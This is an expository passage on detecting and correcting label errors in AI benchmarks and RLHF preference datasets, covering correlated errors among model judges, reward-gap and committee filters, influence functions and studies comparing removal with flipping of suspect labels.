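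Benchmarks written by specialists also have many errors. FutureHouse, a laboratory that develops AI for science, used human reviewers and AI analysis to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The benchmark's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

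### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, at first seemed to get several problems wrong. The study was not designed to find label errors, but when the team went back to the specialists, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

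These disputes could be settled because the answers were numerical. Physicists often express a result as a formula, which can be written in many equivalent ways. Using a language model to decide whether two formulas match would add another source of error, so Chandra and colleagues specified values for the quantities involved. For instance, one problem asks how fast axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The added text gives the refractive index, the axions' speed and other values, and asks for the rate at two masses.

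Two people who derive such a number correctly get the same result whatever notation they use. If their results differ on a fully specified problem, at least one derivation contains a mistake, and a specialist can look for it line by line, so nobody has to trust the model. This matters because GPT-6 Astra, without web access, failed on four problems, two of which it had incorrectly dismissed as impossible to solve.

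Numerical answers can still be ambiguous. Two of the problems left a convention open, so the grading accepts more than one answer. The specialists also rechecked solutions because the model's answer differed, and this check would miss an error that the model and the specialist had both made. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

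The 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, also began with AI flags, but this search was deliberate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, and a full human review was to follow. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 had wrong keys, even a perfect solver could have scored no more than 62% on the old version.

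An earlier correction shows that a model's answer and the key can both be right, but for different questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation found a mistake in the wording of one public problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, while the key contained the answer to the problem its author had meant to write.

### How much is a second judge worth?

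As with the filters of the 1990s, agreement between several models is weaker evidence of a label error when their mistakes overlap. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong, each example has two possible labels, and a judge chooses the wrong one 10% of the time. If one judge flags every label it disagrees with, it flags 450 of the 500 wrong labels and 950 of the 9,500 correct ones, so 32% of the labels it flags are wrong.

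Now add another judge with the same error rate and flag a label only if both judges reject it. If π is the share of labels that are wrong, e is each judge's error rate and b is the probability that both judges err on the same example, then:

probability that a flagged label is wrong = π(1 − 2e + b) / (π(1 − 2e + b) + (1 − π)b)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula b = e² + ρe(1 − e) for two judges with the same error rate e, where ρ is the correlation between their errors.

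| Correlation between the judges' errors | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 405 | 95 | 81% |
| 0.25 | 416 | 309 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 428 | 523 | 45% |
| 1 (identical) | 450 | 950 | 32% |

If the two judges' errors are independent, the second judge removes nine tenths of the false flags. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors more than triples the number that remain. Adding more judges cannot fully solve this problem. If 3% of examples mislead every judge in the same way, a unanimous panel of any size will reject 285 correct labels and at most 485 wrong ones, so its precision cannot exceed 63%.

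The calculation also assumes that judges are no more likely to err on mislabelled examples than on others. That is optimistic, since examples that confused the annotators may also be hard for the models. If so, judges will miss more errors than the table shows.

### Evidence that models share errors

A correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, to judge true and false claims from five datasets. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes", two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.25.

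Choosing judges from different developers helped little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. Differences in accuracy between models mattered more. Gorbett and colleagues also cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that nine leading models used as judges provide about as much independent information as two.

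Models often choose the same wrong option, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. That evidence should still be stronger when there are more than two possible answers, because two mistaken models can then choose different ones. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models that answer questions about images. When two of them were both wrong according to the answer key, they chose the same option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers paired answers to different questions at random. Some of this overlap comes from errors in the key, because two models that both choose the correct answer will match each other but be marked wrong.

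Models share some errors because they learn from the same texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions whose answers differ between a published official text and its later correction. Most responses matched neither version, but of the 127 that matched one, 45% gave the uncorrected version. On three questions, all five models gave the uncorrected answer. For example, they all answered that a certain test for plastics in contact with food was optional under an EU regulation, although the corrected text makes it mandatory. A panel of these five models would have unanimously flagged a correct label for this question as an error.

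Language models can also agree unanimously on a wrong answer to a medical question. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight candidate answers from language models all agreed. The shared answer differed from the answer key for 13.4% of such questions in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and for 79.0% in the much harder MedXpertQA. Some of these keys may be wrong, but it is unlikely that most of MedXpertQA's are. The contrast with MMLU, where the key was wrong in every resolved dispute, is probably due to MMLU's easier questions and the panel of twelve strong models used there. The precision of a unanimous vote on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another.

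Asking a model to reconsider is not enough to expose these errors. Telling it to argue against the consensus changed none of the 746 answers tested. Adding retrieved documents with evidence against the answer overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. New evidence therefore helps to distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, although most wrong answers did not change.

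A judge can also make systematic errors on one type of question. The language-model judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) rejected 62% of the correct answers that a Llama model gave with high confidence to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Llama models trained on these verdicts declined to answer 83% of new country questions that the original model got right almost every time. Models trained on equally strict but random rejections declined 42%. Answer keys can also reject correct answers. The key for NQ-open, a set of factual questions graded by matching text against short reference answers, rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that an audit judged correct.

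### What 96.5% agreement can show

In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used Qwen3.8-27B to write short messages that fit a chosen answer to a question, such as which department should handle a customer's request. A separate pass answered each question without access to the chosen answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages for which the two answers matched. A model from another family then labelled 1,065 held-out messages, and its labels matched the existing ones for 96.5% of them.

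This high agreement makes it unlikely that many labels are random or garbled. The remaining 3.5%, about 37 messages, are a sensible place to look for errors. A classifier trained on Qwen's labels disagreed with those labels on 39.9% of the disputed messages, but on only 12.2% of the others. In about half of the disputes over a choice between named options, the outside model chose the option that classifiers most often confused with the given one.

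The 96.5% figure measures how often the outside model agrees with Qwen's labels, not how many of the labels are correct. No person labelled any of the messages, and Khan and Misri acknowledge that their screening cannot remove errors that both passes make. The screening also discarded messages with disputed answers, so the rest are probably easier than real customer requests. A classifier trained on Qwen's labels can learn Qwen's labelling patterns and match the labels more often than the outside model does, although Khan and Misri treat 96.5% as roughly the ceiling for a classifier's accuracy on them.

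To estimate the error rate, people would have to check the disputed messages and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 19 of the 37 disputed labels were wrong, along with 3% of the other 1,028. About 50 labels, or 4.7%, would be wrong, and the two models would have agreed on 31 of them.

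## How do these methods apply to human preference comparisons?

Developers also train language models on judgements that have no answer key. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person chooses the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a *preference pair*. Developers train a *reward model* on many of these pairs to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. If many of the choices are wrong, the language model can learn to write worse responses.

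### The reward gap is a margin

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one response wins:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. Only their difference matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The *reward gap* is the score of the response labeled as preferred minus the score of the rejected one. The training loss for one pair is −ln(sigmoid(reward gap)).

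Suppose a reward model scores response a at 2 and response b at 0.5. If the annotator chose a, the reward gap is 1.5, the label has a probability of 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose b, the gap is −1.5, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70.

A reward model trained on comparisons is an ordinary classifier with two classes, "the first response is better" and "the second response is better". The two responses' reward scores are its logits, and softmax gives the same probability as the Bradley-Terry formula. The margin is therefore the reward of the recorded choice minus the reward of the other response, and the pair's self-confidence is the probability of the recorded choice. Each training step pushes the margin up with a strength of one minus that probability, so a reward model will probably give a low probability to an isolated wrong label at first and memorise it later,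 as an image network does.

Margin-based scores apply directly to preference comparisons. An auditor can average the reward gap over epochs, which gives the AUM, or use cross-validation to get out-of-sample gaps. Because each comparison has only two classes, the loss, self-confidence and margin from a single set of predictions all rank the pairs in the same order.

AUM's threshold samples are harder to use with preference comparisons, because these have only two possible outcomes and an invented third class would make no sense. An auditor could instead reverse some labels on purpose. But reversing a wrong label corrects it, and reversing the label on two equally good responses does no harm, so some of the reversed labels would not be errors.

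### What confident learning loses

Confident learning also uses a threshold for each class and a table of which classes people confuse. For dogs and foxes, the table describes real confusions, but in preference data the classes are "first" and "second", which usually reflect only the order in which the software showed or stored the responses.

If that order is random, both classes contain the same mix of pairs, so apart from random variation they have the same threshold, which is the average self-confidence of the whole dataset. If that average is 0.7, confident learning flags every pair in which the model gives the rejected response at least a 0.7 probability of being better. The table's two error cells are about equal, so it gives only the estimated error rate. The order is informative only if annotators tend to pick whichever response they see first.

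Classes that describe the responses would be more useful. If an auditor recorded each choice as "longer response preferred" or "shorter response preferred", they could use the table to estimate whether annotators wrongly choose the longer response more often than the shorter one.

Grouping the pairs could restore other information, just as decoupled confident learning uses separate models and thresholds for groups of people. Separate error rates for each annotator could help identify someone who clicks at random, and separate rates for each topic could help identify where annotators lack the knowledge to judge. Grouping by instruction matters when a dataset mixes several kinds of judgement. For example, annotators may prefer a detailed answer to a dangerous question when judging helpfulness but reject it when judging harmlessness. A reward model that does not receive the instruction will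 give a low probability to correct labels of the rarer kind. However, each group needs enough pairs to train a model and set its thresholds.

### A 70% majority has several explanations

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 similar pairs, each with a concise response A and a detailed response B, and each judged by one person. If p is the share of careful annotators who would prefer A and e is the probability that an accident reverses a label, then:

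share of labels for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Very different combinations of p and e give the same result.

| Careful annotators who prefer A | Labels reversed by accident | Labels for A | Labels for B | Labels for B that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 700 | 300 | 300 |
| 90% | 25% | 700 | 300 | 225 |
| 80% | 16.7% | 700 | 300 | 133 |
| 70% | 0% | 700 | 300 | 0 |

A reward model that fits any of these datasets well, without memorising individual pairs, scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Every label for B then has a reward gap of −0.85, whether all 300 of them are wrong or none are. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because A would still be chosen about 70% of the time in every row. In the second row, another 25 people preferred B but accidentally chose A. A detector will miss these wrong labels because their reward gap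 is positive.

In the last row, all 300 labels for B record what the annotators meant. If annotators were told only to choose the better response, these labels follow the instructions as well as the other 700. A minority vote is therefore not an error, just as the less common label on a contested classification example is not. The 300 labels keep the gap between A and B at 0.85. If they were deleted, further training would keep widening the gap.

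Asking the same people again can rule out some explanations. If their preferences are stable and the accidents are independent, everyone in the last row gives the same answer twice. In the second row, a person's two answers match only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

Preferences are often less stable than this test assumes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. Both datasets use scores out of 100. People rate language models' responses in PRISM and how harmful prompts are in PluriHarms.

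In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (20%). One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In that exchange, the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm and a reworded version of it 0.

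Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted 44 cases in PRISM where a person had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, as with the greeting. In 14 cases, people seemed to have judged on the spot, based on what they noticed. For example, one person gave a score of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers separated the first two groups by the topic of the exchange, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of judgement.

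These are ratings of single items. Choices between two responses may be more consistent, because a person who is stricter on one day may score both responses lower and still prefer the same one. The instability matters most when the responses are close in quality, since a person can then give two different answers without selecting either by accident. Repeated labels therefore show which preferences are stable, but not whether a person who changed their answer made a mistake or chose arbitrarily.

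Removing inconsistent annotators can make the remaining labels stricter as well as more consistent. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Annotators can also disagree with each other even if each is consistent and nobody has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 200 comparisons on which annotators had disagreed, 100 from each of two datasets. Some disagreements were about length. Annotators as a group tend to favour longer responses, but individuals often want different amounts of detail. Other disagreements were about layout, personal taste, how much the response should assume about the user, whether a model should refuse a request, or which of two refusals was better.

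### Averaging the reward gap over ten models

The best-known study of detecting label errors in preference data uses the reward gap. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two responses. All ten models trained on the same pairs, but in different random orders. The average of the ten reward gaps was below zero for about 25% of these training pairs.

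In one pair, with an average gap of 0.0027, the user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses only ask what kind the user wants. In another, with a gap of 9.16, the user begins by asking for a singer's home address. The preferred response refuses, and the rejected one supplies an address.

To check the ranking, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge separate validation pairs, which they sorted by average reward gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels in the highest group, 54.4% in a group near zero, which is close to chance, and 16.4% in the lowest. The gap therefore predicts GPT-4's choices well, but the 418 labels that GPT-4 rejected in the lowest group aren't necessarily wrong. If GPT-4 and the reward models both favour long answers, for example, the choices of someone who prefers short ones will get a negative gap and GPT-4 will reject them too.

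In another test, reward models trained only on the lowest-ranked fifth of the data did worse than guessing on the validation set. This is weaker evidence of label errors than it may seem, because Wang and colleagues selected these pairs for having labels that contradict the general pattern. A model trained only on them will learn the reverse pattern, whether the labels are mistakes or minority views.

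For the same reason, 25% is not an estimate of the error rate. In the last row of the table above, 30% of the labels have a negative gap even though nobody made a mistake.

The ranking also has no natural cut-off. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways to clean preference data. When ranking pairs by reward gap, they tried treating the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% as wrong, and reported whichever share gave the best results after training.

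### A committee of outside reward models

Reward models trained on a dataset can learn its systematic errors. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* by using eight existing reward models that had scored well on RewardBench, a public test of such models. For each comparison in Anthropic's data, they counted how many of the eight scored the preferred response higher.

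| Models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Three members of the laboratory then reviewed 160 pairs, 40 from each row. They could choose either response, call both good or call both bad, and they explained their choices. As in the original data collection, they decided for themselves what "better" meant.

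When no model agreed with the label, the reviewers usually preferred the rejected response too. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labeled as preferred suggests asking the dog, while the rejected one suggests a bed and some toys. Among the pairs in this group where most reviewers opposed the label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% to plain mistakes.

Where the reviewers disagreed with each other, plain mistakes explained only 2% of cases. Another 28% involved questions of taste, such as travel recommendations, 29% came from using different criteria, and 37% from applying the same criteria more or less strictly. Questions of taste were common among the helpful pairs on which the committee was also divided. A unanimous rejection of the label is therefore a much better sign of a mistake than a narrow majority against it.

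The reviewers called both responses bad in about a quarter of the 160 pairs, many of them from the harmless part of the data. For example, both responses might explain how to cheat in an exam. The original crowd workers and the reward models still had to choose one, which helps explain why the committee was so often divided on harmless pairs. Reversing the label on such a pair doesn't improve it, because neither response should be preferred.

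The review was small, and the three reviewers agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The eight reward models may also share errors, as language models do when used as judges.

### Tracing errors with a trusted set of comparisons

A committee may not help if annotators and reward models have the same bias, such as a weakness for long or flattering answers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, deal with this by adding a small set of trusted comparisons. An *influence function* estimates how the loss on the trusted set would change if one training pair had slightly more weight:

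influence of pair i = −g(trusted set) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction. TracIn also compares gradients but leaves out H. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would make the reward model worse at predicting the trusted choices, so the pair may be mislabeled.

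Computing the exact inverse of H is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues use an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients. They also compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, the compression takes about 11 hours and the influence calculation takes another 92 seconds.

Two tests of the method used 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The first test reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won, and the second reversed 4.17% so that the more flattering or agreeable response won. The trusted set for the first test contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. The AUC for detecting the reversed labels was 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. Other scores, including self-confidence, reached about 0.6. The errors in each test all favoured the same kind of response,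 so the reward model could learn part of the pattern. It had also trained on the pairs for four epochs and may have memorised some of their labels.

The trusted set supplies the missing information, but it also makes the length test easier. Every reversed label favours the longer response, so flagging every pair in which the longer response won would catch them all. In the validation data, the longer response won 57% of the time. If the training pairs were similar before the reversals, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.70. The influence function's advantage is therefore smaller than the comparison with self-confidence suggests.

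The trusted comparisons must also resemble the data being checked. The method still worked with only 50 trusted comparisons, but its AUC fell to 0.62 when they came from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset.

Min and colleagues then searched Anthropic's original labels for errors that favour long responses. People checked the 100 pairs with the highest influence and judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 pairs to be ties. In a random sample of 100 pairs, 13 labels were wrong, 69 were right and 18 pairs were ties. The flagged pairs contained more than three times as many errors, but over a third of their labels were correct. A trusted set that always favours short answers can easily cause the method to flag a correct label when the longer answer is better.

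### Estimating the probability that each label is right

The same reward gap should count for more or less depending on who gave the label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability for each annotator while they train the language model. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice and η is the annotator's reliability, the probability that the label is right is:

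w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 0.2. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, so the label is probably right despite the model's prediction. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, so the label is probably wrong.

Training alternates between two steps. The first calculates w for every label from the current model and annotator reliabilities. The second trains the model with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice. It also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average w of their labels. A label with a very low w therefore has almost the same effect as a reversed label.

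The formula is equivalent to w = sigmoid(reward gap + ln(η/(1 − η))), so each annotator's reliability shifts all of that person's reward gaps by the same amount. When a dataset does not record who gave each label, as in the main experiments of Cao and colleagues, all labels are treated as the work of one annotator. The shift is then the same for every pair, so w ranks the pairs exactly as the reward gap does.

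Cao and colleagues prove that the reliabilities converge to their true values in an idealised setting where the model's probabilities match people's true preferences. The proof assumes information that the labels alone cannot provide. In the example with 1,000 pairs, this amounts to knowing the first column of the table, from which the second column follows.

In experiments with simulated annotators who differed only in how many errors they made, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones as the researchers added more random errors. The 227 people who labelled MultiPref, a real preference dataset, may also differ in taste. The method gave high reliability estimates to most of them and low estimates to a smaller group. Because it assumes one correct preference for each pair, it cannot show whether the smaller group was careless or had different preferences. Cao and colleagues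 warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as correct.

### Why estimates of the error rate differ

Estimates for Anthropic's data range from less than 5% to more than 25%, mainly because researchers count different things.

| What counts as an error | Share of pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All eight outside models reject the label, and reviewers find a plain mistake | At most 4.6% | Calculated from Yeh and colleagues |
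| All eight outside models reject the label | 7.1% | Yeh and colleagues |
| People judge the label wrong, with ties allowed | 13% (helpful pairs only) | Min and colleagues |
| The average reward gap of ten models is negative | About 25% | Wang and colleagues |
| At least five of eight outside models reject the label | 25.8% | Yeh and colleagues |

The first figure is 7.1% multiplied by the 64% that Yeh and colleagues attributed to plain mistakes. It is based on at most 40 reviewed pairs and counts only mistakes that all eight models rejected. The 13% comes from a random sample of 100, so the true share could easily be anywhere between 8% and 21%.

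Ties alone can substantially change the estimated error rate. Reviewers called 18 of those 100 pairs ties. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random, they would have contradicted about nine more labels, raising the apparent error rate from 13% to 22%.

Agreement rates are just as open to interpretation. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If every pair had one right answer and two people made independent errors at the same rate e, they would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The cited figures would then imply error rates of about 24.5% and 16.4%. If all the disagreement came from differences in taste, the same figures could occur with no errors at all. Cao and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% for pairs that are "corrupted or inconsistent", a description that covers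 both errors and differences in taste.

This uncertainty also affects experiments that add errors to the labels. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (Huang, Ban and colleagues, 2025) added 20% noise to the labels in Anthropic's data to study its effect on training. If 13% of the labels were already wrong and the noise reversed a random fifth of all labels, some reversals would correct existing errors, and the total error rate would be about 28%. It would be 20% if the original labels had all been right.

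## Does cleaning preference data produce better-aligned models?

Because the true labels in preference data are unknown, researchers usually judge a cleaning method by the language model trained on the cleaned data. Yeh and Li did this for 13 methods in PrefCleanBench, a benchmark from September 2025. They trained the same model on the original and cleaned versions of four datasets and compared the resulting models' answers.

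Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many harmful requests, while HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback consist mostly of ordinary questions and tasks. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's scores. The datasets range from about 8,700 to 160,800 training pairs.

Yeh and Li first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the preferred responses in each dataset. They then trained it on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

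Alignment was measured in two ways. The *average reward* is the mean score that the trained model's answers receive from a reward model that was not used in the cleaning. The *win-tie rate* is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scores the trained model's answer at least as high as the answer from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

The table shows the average reward for some of the methods. The committee consists of six public reward models. Flipping a pair means swapping its preferred and rejected responses.

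| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove labels that most of the committee rejects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the same labels | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove labels that the whole committee rejects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove the lowest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
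| Flip the lowest reward gaps | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Remove labels that GPT-4o rejects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the labels that most of the committee rejected was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. But eight of the 13 methods scored lower than no cleaning on HelpSteer2, and ten did on UltraFeedback. Five methods had one version that removed labels and another that flipped them, and removing scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

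Some of these results are hard to explain by label errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs whose labels all six models rejected roughly halved the average reward. Majority voting also removes all of those pairs, and others, yet it gave the best result. The tables give a single figure for each setting, so they don't show how much results vary by chance between training runs, and that variation may be large.

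Keeping the most complex prompts also improved the reward on three datasets, although this method ignores the labels and uses less than 4% of Anthropic's pairs. Part of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had rejected, and many began with a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions that included no product data.

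Majority removal also raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight preference-training algorithms and four datasets. Across five base models trained with DPO, it helped in all ten tests on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

### Why removing can beat flipping

If a detector flags a correct label, removing the pair only loses some data, while flipping the label adds an error. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 2,000 pairs with a precision of 60%. It finds 1,200 errors and flags 800 correct labels.

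| Treatment | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Remove the flagged pairs | 7,200 | 800 | 10% |
| Flip the flagged pairs | 8,400 | 1,600 | 16% |

Flipping reduces the error rate less than removal does because it keeps 2,000 pairs in the dataset, and 40% of them are wrong after flipping, compared with 10% of the other pairs. Flipping also cannot repair a pair whose prompt makes no sense.

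A precision of 60% is realistic for public reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check labels that two such models would have flipped. People agreed with 57% of one model's flips, 61% of the other's and 60% of those from the two combined. Yeh and Li's committee included a version of one of these models.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues then built a better filter from two reward models. One was trained only on comparisons that people had verified, and the other on labels from language models given similar verified examples. People agreed with 92% of this filter's flips, so only 8% of the flipped pairs are wrong, which is about the same error rate as in the rest of the data in the example.

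Adding the flipped pairs also improved reward model training more when humans guided the cleaning. In the last of eight rounds, it raised the average benchmark score from 79.0 to 83.0 with human guidance, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without it. In most earlier rounds without guidance, flipping lowered the score.

Other studies have found benefits from flipping with less precise filters. In 2024, Wang and colleagues flipped the 20% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps, and their reward model did better on validation data. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of Anthropic's labels that were contradicted by a reward model trained on the same data. After DPO, the language model's win rate against its starting version rose from 51.0% to 55.7%. But when Yeh and Li used a similar filter to flip pairs in Anthropic's data, the average reward fell from 6.00 to 5.25. Differences in the models and measures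 may explain the conflict. *RLTHF* also did not test removal, so its result does not show that flipping is better than removing pairs.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared both treatments on Anthropic's data. They gave a language model a similar comparison as a worked example and measured how this changed the probability it assigned to the recorded choice. They flagged pairs with unusually large changes in either direction, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge each flagged pair alongside a conflicting neighbour.

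One version of the training data deleted the pairs that Gemini flagged as faulty. Another flipped 2,890 of them and deleted 974 in which neither response deserved to win. The trained model predicted 68.45% of held-out human choices without cleaning, 68.76% after deletion and 68.96% after flipping. The difference between flipping and deletion was 17 of 8,535 test pairs, with one training run for each version, which is too small to settle which works better.

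### Do higher scores mean better answers?

The most successful method in PrefCleanBench used a reward model to select which pairs to remove, and another reward model scored the trained model. If both reward models give higher scores to long answers, for example, cleaning may raise the trained model's score by leading it to write longer answers, even if they don't help users more.

Using a different reward model for the score only partly prevents this. Yeh and Li chose their committee from the top of the RewardBench ranking. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models in that ranking shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

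Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models. Majority removal came first on all four datasets with one model, but with the other, every cleaning method scored below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. The second model comes from the same developer as one of the committee members, so it is not fully independent either.

The win-tie rate has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o was both a judge of the results and one of the cleaners. Even so, removing the labels that GPT-4o rejected led to a win-tie rate of only 49% on Anthropic's data and 47% on HelpSteer2.

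Counting ties as successes is a bigger problem. Two equally good models that tie on 20% of prompts will each have a win-tie rate of 60%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, flipping the majority-rejected labels halved the average reward but still produced a win-tie rate of 55%. With only 200 prompts, sampling error can also move the rate by about seven percentage points in either direction.

A human evaluation could show whether cleaning helps the people who use the model. Users would compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. They would need to include people whose preferences the filter tends to remove. If 55% of users preferred the model trained on cleaned data, reliably distinguishing this from an even split would take about 800 comparisons.

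Yeh and Li had people judge answers to 50 prompts from Anthropic's data, but only to check GPT-4o's verdicts. They describe the agreement as high but give no figure, and they do not report which model people preferred.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also collected human judgements, and their best reward model matched these judgements on 81.2% of held-out comparisons, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that human-guided curation can produce a good reward model. But they used only automatic benchmarks to evaluate the language models trained with it.

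The test by Song and colleagues avoids some of the circularity because it uses people's recorded choices. The gain is only half a percentage point, though, and predicting people's choices is different from writing answers they prefer.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can measure how much label errors harm training by adding them on purpose. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to label pairs of summaries and chat responses, and treated those labels as correct. They then corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels and trained a small language model on the resulting data with DPO. They used the same reward model to compare the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

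When the error rate was below 30%, adding 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies to error rates above 40%, which makes preference training seem more fragile than it is. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons. In the worked example above, cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% would therefore bring only a moderate gain.

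Gao, Alon and Metzler also tested filtering and found that it made no difference when they flipped labels at random, but helped when pairs with similar true rewards were more likely to be mislabeled. In one setting where 20% of labels were wrong, the chance of a wrong label was 36% for a pair whose true rewards differed by 0.5 and about 3% for a pair whose true rewards differed by 3.

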